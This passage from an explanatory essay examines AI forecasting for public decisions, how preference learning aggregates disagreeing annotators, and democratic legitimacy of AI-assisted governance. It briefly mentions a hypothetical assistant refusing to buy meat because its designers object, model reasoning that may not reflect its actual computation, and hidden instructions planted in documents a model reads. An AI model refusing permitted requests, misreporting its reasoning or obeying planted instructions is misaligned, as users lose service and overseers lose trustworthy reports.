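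Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results come from a single round in 2024, while the machines keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the market questions, which come with the market's current price. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, it found none, human or AI, that reliably beat that price. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the Metaculus Cup runs for only four months and that the AI's opponents there aren't necessarily the best forecasters.

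Even so, AI forecasts are no longer obviously worse than those of skilled people, and they are much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The public body could sensibly ask an AI whether the barrier will run over budget or its contractor will go bankrupt.

The answers to such "if" questions don't show what a policy would change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer might be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. About a year before the essay was published, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on questions without a condition.

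Researchers there are now testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. They can't do this with a country, and no one has yet had time to check an AI's forecast over five years, let alone 50.

### Rare disasters

The barrier's value depends heavily on very rare storms. Suppose a big enough storm would break it, and no such storm appears in 40 years of records. We would see a record like that 96% of the time if the yearly chance of such a storm were 1 in 1,000, and 67% of the time if it were 1 in 100. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only chances above about 7.2% a year.

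That range is wide enough to change the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the barrier breaks in the year the calculation covers, costing the future people an average of two points each instead of giving them 0.3. Their expected gain is then:

0.3 × (1 − *p*) − 2 × *p*

The earlier calculation showed that, without discounting, the barrier needs this gain to be above 0.15, which happens if *p* is below about 6.5%. The barrier is therefore clearly the better choice at 1% but not at 7%, and the 40-year record is compatible with both values. A larger model trained on the same record can't distinguish between them. Evidence from other coasts and from the physics of storms could help, and AI can greatly reduce the computing needed to simulate the weather.

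### Failures that spread

*Systemic risk* is the danger that a failure in one part of a connected system will spread to the rest. In September 2022, the price of British government bonds fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts. Many pension funds had borrowed using these bonds as security, and now had to find more cash. Selling bonds to get it was a reasonable plan for any one fund as long as few others did the same, but many funds sold at once, which lowered the price further and forced them to sell more. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds.

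The Bank later asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms how they would act in a severe shock. In its final report on this system-wide exploratory scenario (2024), it found that banks would be unlikely to lend as much as the other firms hoped to borrow. Even if a twin of each firm had predicted that firm's plans perfectly, the twins could still have been wrong about the market, because the plans couldn't all succeed. A useful simulation therefore has to model the connections between firms as well as the firms themselves.

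The climate has connections of this kind too. Meltwater from Greenland can weaken the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Weaker currents would leave more heat in the Southern Ocean, which could speed up melting in West Antarctica. *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* (Wunderling et al., 2024) reviews such links and concludes that most of them make the system less stable. However, weaker currents would also cool Greenland and protect its ice.

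Nobody can reliably predict when the Atlantic currents might collapse. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used past sea temperatures to estimate that it would happen between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, varied the data and assumptions within reason and got dates from 2050 to 8065. An AI system that gave the public body a single date in that range would hide how little anyone knows.

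### When many governments use one model

A shared model can itself create systemic risk. Suppose 20 governments each rely on a forecasting model with a 5% chance of missing a coming crisis. If they use separate models with unrelated errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one government misses it, but only a 0.3% chance that five or more do. If they all use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all 20 miss it, and otherwise none do.

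The average number of failures is the same in both cases. The shared model will look better in most years, but when it fails, no neighbour will have prepared, so none will be able to help. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar worry about banks, warning that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

Buying models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Qu's *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, a student prize essay that favours simulated policy tests, suggests running each simulation on several models and treats agreement between them as strong evidence that the result is valid. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong on one set of tests. Agreement between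 models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. A country with no forecasting office might still be safer with a shared model than with none, provided somebody there is paid to look for what the model misses.

### When people respond to the policy

The American economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that patterns in past data may break down when a government bases policy on them. This argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, is that the patterns depend on what people expected, and a new policy changes what they expect. For example, data from before a storm barrier was built might show that few people build houses near the shore. Once the barrier is up, people may decide the shore is safe and build there, so a storm that breaks the barrier does more harm than the same storm would have done before.

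Zheng and colleagues claim that their method avoids the Lucas critique because their agents adapt to each new tax. This is partly right, and it is an advantage over extrapolating from past behavior, but the agents can respond only in ways the simulation allows. They could shift income between years but couldn't emigrate or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the absence of responses outside the model.

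Forecasts can also change what they forecast. Suppose 10% of the shops in a seaside town would close if the ministry published nothing, and every two points in a published forecast frighten one more per cent of owners into closing:

closures = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

If the ministry publishes a forecast of 10%, then 15% close, but if it publishes 20%, exactly 20% close. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can often find a figure like this, which stays correct once published. But here the accurate forecast doubles the closures, and a ministry that judged its AI only on accuracy would never notice the harm. A good flood warning, by contrast, prevents the deaths it predicts because people leave the town.

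### Aiming at a welfare score

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. This can happen to a welfare score even if nobody cheats. Suppose a ministry's forecasts of life satisfaction typically miss by 0.1 points, and it is choosing among policies that have no effect. On average, the highest forecast will show a gain of 0.15 points if it compares 10 policies, 0.32 if it compares 1,000, and 0.49 if it compares a million.

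An AI that searches faster finds more policies whose benefits the model overestimates. If the barrier's 0.3-point gain came from searching a thousand designs, the whole gain might be an error. The public body can guard against this by testing the winning design on evidence that wasn't used to choose it.

People may also change their answers. If money goes to places with low life satisfaction, families in South will soon learn that answering 4 brings in more money than answering 5. Scores would then fall without anyone's life getting worse, and the survey would no longer measure what it did before funding depended on it.

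Even an accurate measure may capture only part of a policy's goal. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a 2014 reform that paid private companies to reduce reoffending in England and Wales. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22% more offences each. This doesn't prove that the companies were gaming the measure. Gilbert's main complaint is that the results took two years to arrive and nobody could tell which company was responsible for them.

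She still wants governments to use AI more. She has watched four men from the same school make policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer, and thinks it failed because nobody asked obvious questions. Her example is a strong reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal civil service, because using a flawed model to predict what probation officers would say is better than not considering their views at all.

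Another reply is that governments don't need to be right the first time. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) proposes using AI to monitor policies continuously and suggest corrections when results drift, while people keep the final decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) doubts this will be enough. He expects that agencies will use AI to produce better-looking justifications for their decisions if their incentives stay the same, and he wants reforms that hold them accountable for outcomes.

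Broughel's worry seems most serious where results take a long time to appear. The public body could try the transfer on a small scale and stop within a year if it went badly, but it can't test a flood barrier by building part of one. The officials who relied on the forecast for 2076 will have retired by the time anyone can check it.

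## How AI systems combine conflicting human values

Even if an AI system could forecast the effects of both projects perfectly, the public body would still need a way to weigh the wishes of people who want the barrier against those of people who want the transfer. AI companies already face a smaller version of this problem. They train chatbots on the judgments of people who disagree about what a good answer is, and must combine those judgments into one model's behaviour.

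### Whose values, measured how, combined how

It is tempting to tell an AI system simply to follow society's values. Seth Baum (2020), who studies global catastrophic risks, objected that society has no single set of values to follow until somebody has made three choices:

- *Standing*: whose values count. Children, foreigners, animals and people not yet born might or might not.
- *Measurement*: how to find out what those values are, for instance by holding a vote or by watching what people do.
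- *Aggregation*: how to combine the values of people who disagree.

Elections and markets combine people's values differently. In an election each voter gets one vote, but in a market the wishes of rich people count for more. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) argues that AI designers can't leave it to society to decide whose values to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, because the designers would first have to decide whom to ask, how to ask them and how to count the answers.

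Suppose somebody asks a chatbot, "My widowed father is getting frail. Should he move in with us?" In North, 40% of people think the best answer is yes, and in South 70% do. The populations are equal, so 55% of people overall favour yes. But if 80% of the company's *annotators*, the people it pays to judge answers, are hired in North, only 46% of them will favour yes.

Companies have often found annotators through online job services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, according to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) treats annotators as a sample of a population too large to ask. He proves that a big enough random sample will come close to the population's views, and that halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many answers. This works only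 if the sample is random, so hiring four times as many people in North would give the company a more precise estimate of North's views only.

Aggregation can matter just as much. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Here the options are answers to the question about the father, and "depends" advises talking it over with him:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
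|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | Depends |
| 4 | Yes | Depends | No |
| 9 | No | Depends | Yes |
| 4 | Depends | Yes | No |
| 2 | Depends | No | Yes |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three respectable voting rules. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, picks "depends" with 25 points, against 24 for "no" and 20 for "yes". Instant runoff eliminates "depends", which has the fewest first places, and "yes" then beats "no" by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. The majorities form a cycle, so it ignores the narrowest one, the 12 to 11 for "yes" over "no", and picks "no".

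### From pairs of answers to one score

Most companies don't choose a voting rule when they train a chatbot. They use *learning from human feedback*, which usually has four steps:

1. A language model produces two answers to the same question.
2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. Engineers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score.
4. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before.

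The third step normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that links scores to choices. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. Engineers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. The formula treats disagreement as noise, as if all annotators had the same opinion and sometimes clicked the wrong button. That is reasonable when the question is whether some code runs, but when it is about a frail father, annotators may disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

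The fourth step can turn a small lead for one answer into a large one. In the ideal case, training multiplies the chance of each answer by *e*^(*s* × score), where *s* is how hard the engineers push towards high scores, and then rescales the chances to add up to 100%. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer "yes" to "no", which makes the score for "yes" 0.2 points higher, and the original model gave the two answers equally often. If *s* is 10, the trained model will say "yes" 88% of the time.

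### The voting rule inside the training

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when engineers fit a single reward model to the preferences of people who really disagree. In an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the model ranks the answers exactly as the Borda count would.

Training adjusts each answer's score until the share of comparisons it is predicted to win equals the share it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by the share of comparisons they win. The Borda count ranks options the same way, because each voter gives an option one point for every rival it beats on that voter's ballot.

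So companies that thought they were estimating what people like have, roughly speaking, been using the Borda count, a voting rule that favours compromises. It picks "depends" in the example above, though only 6 of the 23 people put that answer first. Halpern and colleagues note the usual complaint that the rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Blandness may be the smaller problem for a chatbot that talks to millions of strangers.

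Actual training differs from the ideal case. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, notes that annotators may see long or controversial answers more often than other answers, and that different groups may judge different pairs. When annotators disagree about a pair, some companies also replace their split votes with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the rule, so that each answer is scored by how many others it beats in a majority vote, and a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one.

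Near-duplicate answers can change which answer wins a Borda count, and language models produce them constantly because they can word the same answer in dozens of ways. Suppose that in another group of annotators 60% prefer "yes" to "no", 50% prefer "yes" to "depends", and 65% prefer "no" to "depends". On average "yes" wins 55% of its comparisons and "no" wins 52.5%, so "yes" comes first. Adding a reworded copy of "depends", the lowest-scoring answer, lowers the average for "yes" to 53.3% and raises the average for "no" to 56.7%, so "no" comes first instead.

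Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. But it requires a measure of closeness, and one based on wording would place "he should move in" closer to "he should not move in" than to "give him the spare room". Engineers would have to choose a measure based on meaning, and the results would depend on their choice.

In practice, a reward model also has to score answers using features they share, because otherwise it couldn't score answers that annotators never saw. Ge and colleagues proved that this restriction can make a model reverse a preference that every annotator holds.

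Here is a small case. Suppose the reward model adds up two features of an answer, how strongly it urges family duty and how clearly someone has written it. Sixty per cent of annotators always choose the answer that urges duty more, and 40% the one that urges it less. If two answers urge it equally, everybody chooses the clearer one. The annotators compare these four answers:

| Answer | Duty | Clarity |
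|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, slightly clearer | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mild | 1 | 0 |
| Forceful | 2 | 1 |

Annotators prefer the forceful answer to the neutral one by 60% to 40%, and they prefer the mild answer to the neutral one by the same margin. In a model that adds up features, the forceful answer should win by more because it has twice as much duty. The model can fit the equal margins only by counting the forceful answer's clarity against it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula gives duty a weight of about 0.29 and clarity a weight of about −0.07. The model therefore scores the slightly clearer neutral answer below the other neutral answer, although every annotator prefers the clearer one.

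Halpern and colleagues report that the problem also affects more flexible models. The proofs show that it can happen but not how often, and annotators are rarely unanimous. Still, unanimous agreement is the clearest signal annotators can give, and ordinary voting rules never reverse it.

### When strength of feeling drops out

A comparison records which answer somebody prefers but not how much they care. Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B. Everybody's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, on a scale that means the same for everyone:

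| Group | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

B is better on average, since the majority barely cares which answer it gets and the minority cares a lot. Whether training favors B depends on how people choose. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit to them multiplied by a number *β*, called the *inverse temperature*. When *β* is 0, people pick at random. As *β* rises, they more reliably pick the answer that benefits them more.

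If *β* is 10, people in the majority choose A only 73% of the time, because the two answers are almost equally good for them. People in the minority almost never choose A. Overall, A wins about 44% of comparisons (0.6 × 73%), and training correctly favours B. If *β* is 50, the majority chooses A more than 99% of the time, so A wins about 60% of comparisons and training favours it even though it is the worse answer. Training switches from B to A at a *β* of about 16.

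More reliable annotators lead to a worse result here because the majority's mistakes were the only sign that its preference was weak. When people make no mistakes, weak and strong preferences produce the same choices.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get using *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of what a method picks. Choosing A in the example gives a ratio of 0.66 to 0.40, or 1.65, and other cases give higher ratios.

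Suppose *β* is 10, and 9% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 91% get nothing from the special answer and 0.02 from each of the others. Every comparison between answers then splits about 50-50. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can pick out the special answer, however many people take part. Yet its average benefit is 0.09, about five times the 0.018 that each other answer provides.

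Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β* ÷ 2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) ÷ (1 − *e*^(−*β*))

The unavoidable minimum distortion is about 5 when *β* is 10 and about 25 when *β* is 50. With ordinary reward learning, if engineers don't limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour, the distortion can't exceed the square of this minimum. For large *β*, it can reach at least about *β*, which is twice the minimum.

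With the usual penalty for moving too far, the distortion of ordinary reward learning can grow exponentially with *β*. This can happen when annotators mostly compare answers with a popular one that the language model will hardly ever give. The scores then reflect how each answer does against that popular answer, and can be a very poor guide to which of the answers the model does give is better. Using the model's own typical answers in the comparisons would be an easy precaution, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case.

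These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that deployed chatbots come near them. They also assume that one person's 0.5 is as much benefit as another's, which is the problem calibration questions were meant to solve. B stays ahead in the example unless a point for the minority is worth less than about a fifth of a point for the majority, but the result in closer cases would depend on that assumption.

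### Lotteries and better questions

Fitting a single score forces the answers into a ranking even when majority preferences form a cycle. A *maximal lottery* avoids this by assigning each answer a probability of being chosen. It sets the probabilities so that no other answer, or mixture of answers, would beat the lottery in majority votes on average. If one answer beats each of the others, the lottery always picks it.

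For the 23 people in the earlier example, the lottery has a 7 in 11 chance of picking "no", a 3 in 11 chance of picking "yes" and a 1 in 11 chance of picking "depends". Each answer's chance is proportional to the margin of the vote between the other two. The lottery is least likely to pick "depends", which the Borda count ranked first.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to a whole language model, training it against rival versions of itself to produce the answer that annotators would prefer. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, even with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is an advantage over ordinary reward learning, but the method doesn't recover information missing from the data. When A wins 60% of comparisons in the example above, the lottery picks A every time. The method also assumes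 that people will accept an answer that depends partly on chance, and Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still affect it.

Another approach is to collect more information from each annotator. If half of all annotators choose A over B, everybody might be indifferent, or two camps might disagree passionately. Asking the same people again could distinguish these cases, because passionate people would give the same answer and indifferent people would often switch, unless they repeated their first answer to seem consistent. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person, or asking for the best of three answers, can be enough to identify the kinds of people in the population. An engineer could then use a prioritarian rule instead of the plain sum.

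This seems the most promising remedy for the example, since the problem there is missing information and asking a few more questions takes little effort. But the proofs assume that people's choices follow a known formula and that a fairly simple set of features explains their tastes. The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel, though a slow answer might only mean that they were interrupted.

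### Dilemmas from 233 countries and territories

The largest study of moral disagreement between cultures suggests that the disagreement isn't random, so a single compromise may not suit everybody. In that study, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues used a website to collect almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The website showed them a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom the car should hit, for example an old man or two children.

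Most participants everywhere preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied, and countries fell into three broad groups. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in one of mostly Latin American countries. Participants were self-selected and disproportionately young, educated men, so the results are better evidence that cultures differ than of what people in any one country think.

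Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues then used such answers to build the kind of system that Baum's three choices describe. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), they modelled the judgments of about 1.3 million visitors, averaged the models into one, and used it to decide new dilemmas. The average weights every visitor equally, so countries with more visitors count for more.

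*Pluralistic alignment* is the attempt to build AI systems that represent several points of view instead of averaging them. Engineers can sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each group. A chatbot can then show a user several answers, write a statement that all the groups could accept, or give each user the answer that suits their group. In the example with A and B, giving each group its favourite answer raises the average benefit to 0.72, higher than either answer achieves alone.

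Giving people separate answers works when one person's answer doesn't have to apply to anyone else. But a self-driving car can't follow each person's view of whom it should hit in a crash, and a public body can't build a barrier only for those who want it. People also care about what others receive. Stanford's textbook chapter gives the example of not wanting a chatbot to tell anyone how to build a bomb. Offering a separate model to people who want the instructions wouldn't address that objection. Even where separate answers are possible, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalising them may narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already think.

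When a system must give one answer, it can at least make the vote behind that answer visible. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a method in which the engineer builds a small reward model for each of many annotators, picks some of the models as a jury, and has them rank possible answers. An explicit voting rule chooses the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because adding a near-duplicate answer doesn't change its result. As values change, the engineer asks new people a few questions and adds them to the pool of jurors, which takes far fewer resources than retraining everything.

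So far she has tried this only on invented annotators meant to resemble people of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. In those trials, both the voting rule and the mix of jurors could change the outcome considerably. An outsider could see this and object to it, which is harder when the voting rule is hidden in a reward model.

### Are preferences the wrong input?

All the methods so far start from people's choices. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reviews the case against this, much of it from a paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. People's choices can be a poor guide to what is good for them, as with the nurse who kept driving. Annotators also get tired, according to Stanford's textbook chapter, and by their three-hundredth pair of answers they may just pick the longer one.

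Preference data also leave out people's reasons. If two annotators reject an answer, one because it is cruel and the other because it is dull, the data record the same choice for both. Li describes proposals to record "thick" values, which include an account of what makes something good or bad, so that others can judge whether those values should guide a system.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. A hospital's system would follow standards of medical ethics instead of the average preferences of patients, nurses and doctors. For self-driving cars, such norms can conflict with average preferences. Most visitors to the Moral Machine website would spare a child over an old man, but in 2017 a German government commission ruled out choosing between potential victims by age.

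Somebody has to settle on the norms, and people disagree about those too. The commission's members had to reach a common position by some method of their own. Li adds that a process built on discussion may favour groups with the time and organisation to take part. This objection is correct that choices between pairs of answers are limited evidence of what people value, but someone still has to make the three choices, even with richer evidence.

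### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, tried to deal with mistaken preferences and disagreement together. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines a man who must choose between two boxes, one containing a diamond. The man asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. A helpful friend who knew where the diamond was would give him box B.

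Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wished to be. It would act where those improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

In the box example, the man's goal stays the same and only his belief about where the diamond is has to change. Extrapolating someone's views on whether a frail father should live with his children is harder, because she might come to value duty more after reading one set of books and independence more after reading another. There may be no fact about which version of her is the improved one. Broome's reply to Harsanyi also applies here, since people who understood everything about one another's upbringing might still want different things.

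A worse problem is that nobody could check the result. Developers can catch a reward model that misjudges annotators, because it will fail to predict their next choices. But if an AI announced that humanity would want to abolish privacy after a thousand years of reflection, people's horror would not be evidence against the claim, because they haven't done that reflecting. Baum quotes Yudkowsky as saying the AI could defer to ordinary votes "when people are grown enough to handle it", but the AI or its designers would have to judge when that is.

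Extrapolation is more useful as a limited correction. To find out whether people would still want something if they knew the barrier might fail, an adviser can tell them it might fail and let them answer for themselves.

### Changing the values to change the result

If an AI system follows society's values, people have a reason to influence what it takes those values to be. Baum groups the ways of doing this under his three choices. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or combine the answers in a way that favours one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. Once the system is running, outsiders can stop rivals from taking part or pressure them into changing their views.

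In Baum's most extreme case, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everybody alive, while another spends its money on weapons. The second country can then kill everyone in the first, and the AI will follow the survivors' values without breaking its own rule. Past violence has a similar effect. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, and that an AI following today's majority would give those values less weight because genocide reduced the number of people who hold them. If the values of AI systems were ever counted too, someone could control the result by making copies of an AI.

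Fixing the list of people on a certain date would remove the reward for killing anyone later, but it would also exclude everyone born after that date, including the 20 million future people. Baum argues more generally that a system needs a standard for judging attempts to change people's values, and that this standard can't come from those values. The standard also can't forbid all influence. Teaching ethics and making an honest argument about flood barriers both change what people value, and hardly anyone would want to ban them.

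Most of this is remote from present AI systems. Baum says that few systems designed to follow society's values exist, and that researchers built most of them for study. More ordinary manipulation is a nearer danger, since a designer can choose a defensible method for a bad reason. Anyone who had seen the 23 people's rankings could get whichever answer they liked by picking the right voting rule, and there are respectable arguments for each rule.

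The public body could do the same. If its officials wanted the barrier, they could give future people full standing, ask residents whether they want to protect their grandchildren from flooding, and add up the points. If they wanted the transfer, they could count only people alive now, ask whether families in need should get help this year, and give extra weight to the worse off. An AI system could carry out either plan without error. Officials would find it harder to rig the result if they had to publish whom they would count, what they would ask, and how they would combine the answers before anyone saw those answers.

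## What democratic legitimacy requires of an AI that weighs interests

Suppose the officials do publish whom they will count, what they will ask and how they will combine the answers. An AI system follows the plan exactly, and the result favors the barrier. A woman in South can still question the legitimacy of the decision by asking what gives the officials or the system the right to make it for her. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the standard of legitimacy to town councils and international agencies as well as states, and it would apply equally to anyone who ruled through an AI system.

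It is easy to confuse legitimacy with three other things that a decision can have:

- *Correctness.* Suppose a hacker steals the public body's money and pays a contractor to build the barrier. Even if the barrier really is the better project, the hacker had no right to choose it.
- *Popularity.* Suppose 80% of people trust an AI system to choose because its maker has published a forged record of accurate forecasts. The German sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for this kind of belief, which helps to explain why people obey. But a forgery can produce the belief, so the belief alone can't give anyone the right to rule.
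- *Legality.* Under apartheid, South Africa's parliament passed racial laws by the proper procedure and its courts enforced them, but most of the people living under those laws could not vote. A minister with broad powers to sign contracts might lawfully hand the choice between the projects to a company's software, without any voter or legislator having considered it.

### Four accounts of the right to decide

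Philosophers have mostly looked for the source of legitimacy in consent, fair procedure, public justification or good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) reviews all four.

John Locke thought nobody could come under another's political power without consent. This explains what is wrong with the hacker, but hardly anyone has ever agreed to be governed. Locke said that people consent tacitly, for instance by living in a country. David Hume replied that a poor man who can't afford to leave his country has no more consented to its government than someone carried aboard a ship asleep has consented to the captain's rule. The same goes for a pensioner who clicks "accept" because the state pays pensions only through its AI portal.

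Immanuel Kant asked instead whether everyone *could* have consented to a law. This avoids Hume's objection, but it makes consent too easy to fabricate. A company could simulate all eight billion people and predict that each would agree, even though no real person had. The American philosopher John Simmons objects that an argument that people should accept a government does not show that they have accepted it.

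On the second account, decisions are legitimate when they come from a *fair procedure among equals*. People will always disagree about projects like the barrier, and an equal vote settles the matter without ranking anyone's judgement below anyone else's. The philosopher David Estlund points out that tossing a coin is fair too. Defenders of democracy can answer that a coin toss gives everybody an equal chance of getting their way but no influence over the result, whereas voters can argue, organise and change it.

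*Public justification* means giving people reasons they can accept. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. An official may defend the barrier by saying that it will save lives, but not by saying that God prefers North. It is hard to decide who counts as reasonable. Few policies will pass if everyone who disagrees sincerely counts, and almost any will if only people who share the official's outlook do. Some philosophers do not require shared reasons, and would accept a barrier that fishermen support for the sake of the harbour and parents support for the sake of the school.

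The last account bases legitimacy on *good results*. Jeremy Bentham thought a law's legitimacy depended on whether it made citizens happier. Joseph Raz thought an authority was legitimate if people acted better on the reasons they really have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Rawls objected that the utilitarian form of this account will convince only the people who gain. If the public body tells South that the barrier produces 3 million more points, South can reply that it receives none of them.

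Good results can also be an argument for democracy. Suppose one of two options is correct and each voter has a 51% chance of choosing it. By the *Condorcet jury theorem*, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. This holds only if voters make their mistakes independently, which they won't if they all ask the same AI for advice. And if each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single voter. Amartya Sen found that democracies prevent famines, an advantage that depends less on such assumptions.

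### Six tests for the public body

Someone who accepts any of these accounts has reasons to want some of the following from a body that decides through AI:

| Requirement | Main source | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Consent, fair procedure | Did the people it governs, or representatives they can vote out, agree to let the system make this kind of decision? |
| Equal standing | Fair procedure | Does a resident of South have as much influence over the system's rules as a resident of North? |
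| Reasons people can follow | Public justification | Can she find out which rule and which figures decided the matter, and check the sum? |
| Contestability | Fair procedure, public justification | Can she object, before the money is gone, to somebody able to change the result? |
| Accountability | Consent, good results | Does a named person answer for mistakes and risk losing their job over them? |
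| Power to revoke | Consent, good results | Could voters end the arrangement next year, and could the ministry still do the work without it? |

A body could fail the last test without breaking any promise. If the ministry dismisses its economists because the system is cheaper, voters keep the formal power to switch the system off but can no longer exercise it.

In practice, procedures matter most to the people who lose. Lazar and Manuali argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024) that a procedure for settling conflicts of interest has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. A majority vote meets these conditions if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities. Anyone can recount the ballots. Lazar and Manuali think language models can't meet the conditions now and perhaps never will. A model might give a different answer on a second run, and someone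 with a stake in the answer might hide instructions in the documents it reads, so South would have little reason to accept defeat.

Asking the model to explain itself helps less than one would expect, because its displayed reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, points out that courts and parliaments have spent centuries learning to test whether officials' stated reasons are the real ones, and can cross-examine them under oath. Nobody has a reliable way to do this with a model. The draft recommends that public bodies record each decision, including the information used, the model version, and the sources it consulted.

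With such records, an auditor could also repeat the calculation with South's and North's names swapped and see whether the answer changed. Nobody can run this check on a minister. The result would be good evidence about equal treatment, but it wouldn't show that anyone had agreed to the rule.

### The argument against letting present systems decide

The main argument against using AI to weigh the interests of whole populations has five steps:

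1. Anyone who settles trade-offs among billions of people exercises power over them.
2. Nobody should exercise such power through a system that doesn't reliably pursue the weighing it was given.
3. Nobody should exercise it without authorisation from the people affected.
4. Present AI systems are not reliable in this way, and the people affected have not authorised them.
5. So present AI systems should not settle such trade-offs.

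The conclusion follows from the first four steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The argument doesn't rule out using AI for advice, and it would have to be revised if AI systems or the institutions around them changed.

### When advice becomes power

An adviser seems to have no power over anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes a *theoretical authority*, an expert such as a weather forecaster whose advice people are free to ignore, from a *practical authority*, such as a harbour master who closes the port, who can impose duties. If an AI system only forecasts the effects of the barrier, the argument's first step doesn't apply to it.

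Software can control people without giving them orders, however. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) imagine a personal assistant that won't buy meat because its designers object to meat. The assistant makes no claim to be obeyed. It simply doesn't place the order. They argue that this isn't coercion as long as the user can easily shop in person or switch to another assistant, but it could become coercion if that assistant were the only practical way to shop. (They add that the coercion would come from whoever set the rules, with the AI as their instrument.)

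Their point is a good reason to care more about the values of a system that allocates public money than about those of one chatbot among many, because a resident of South who dislikes the result can't take her share of the budget to a rival public body.

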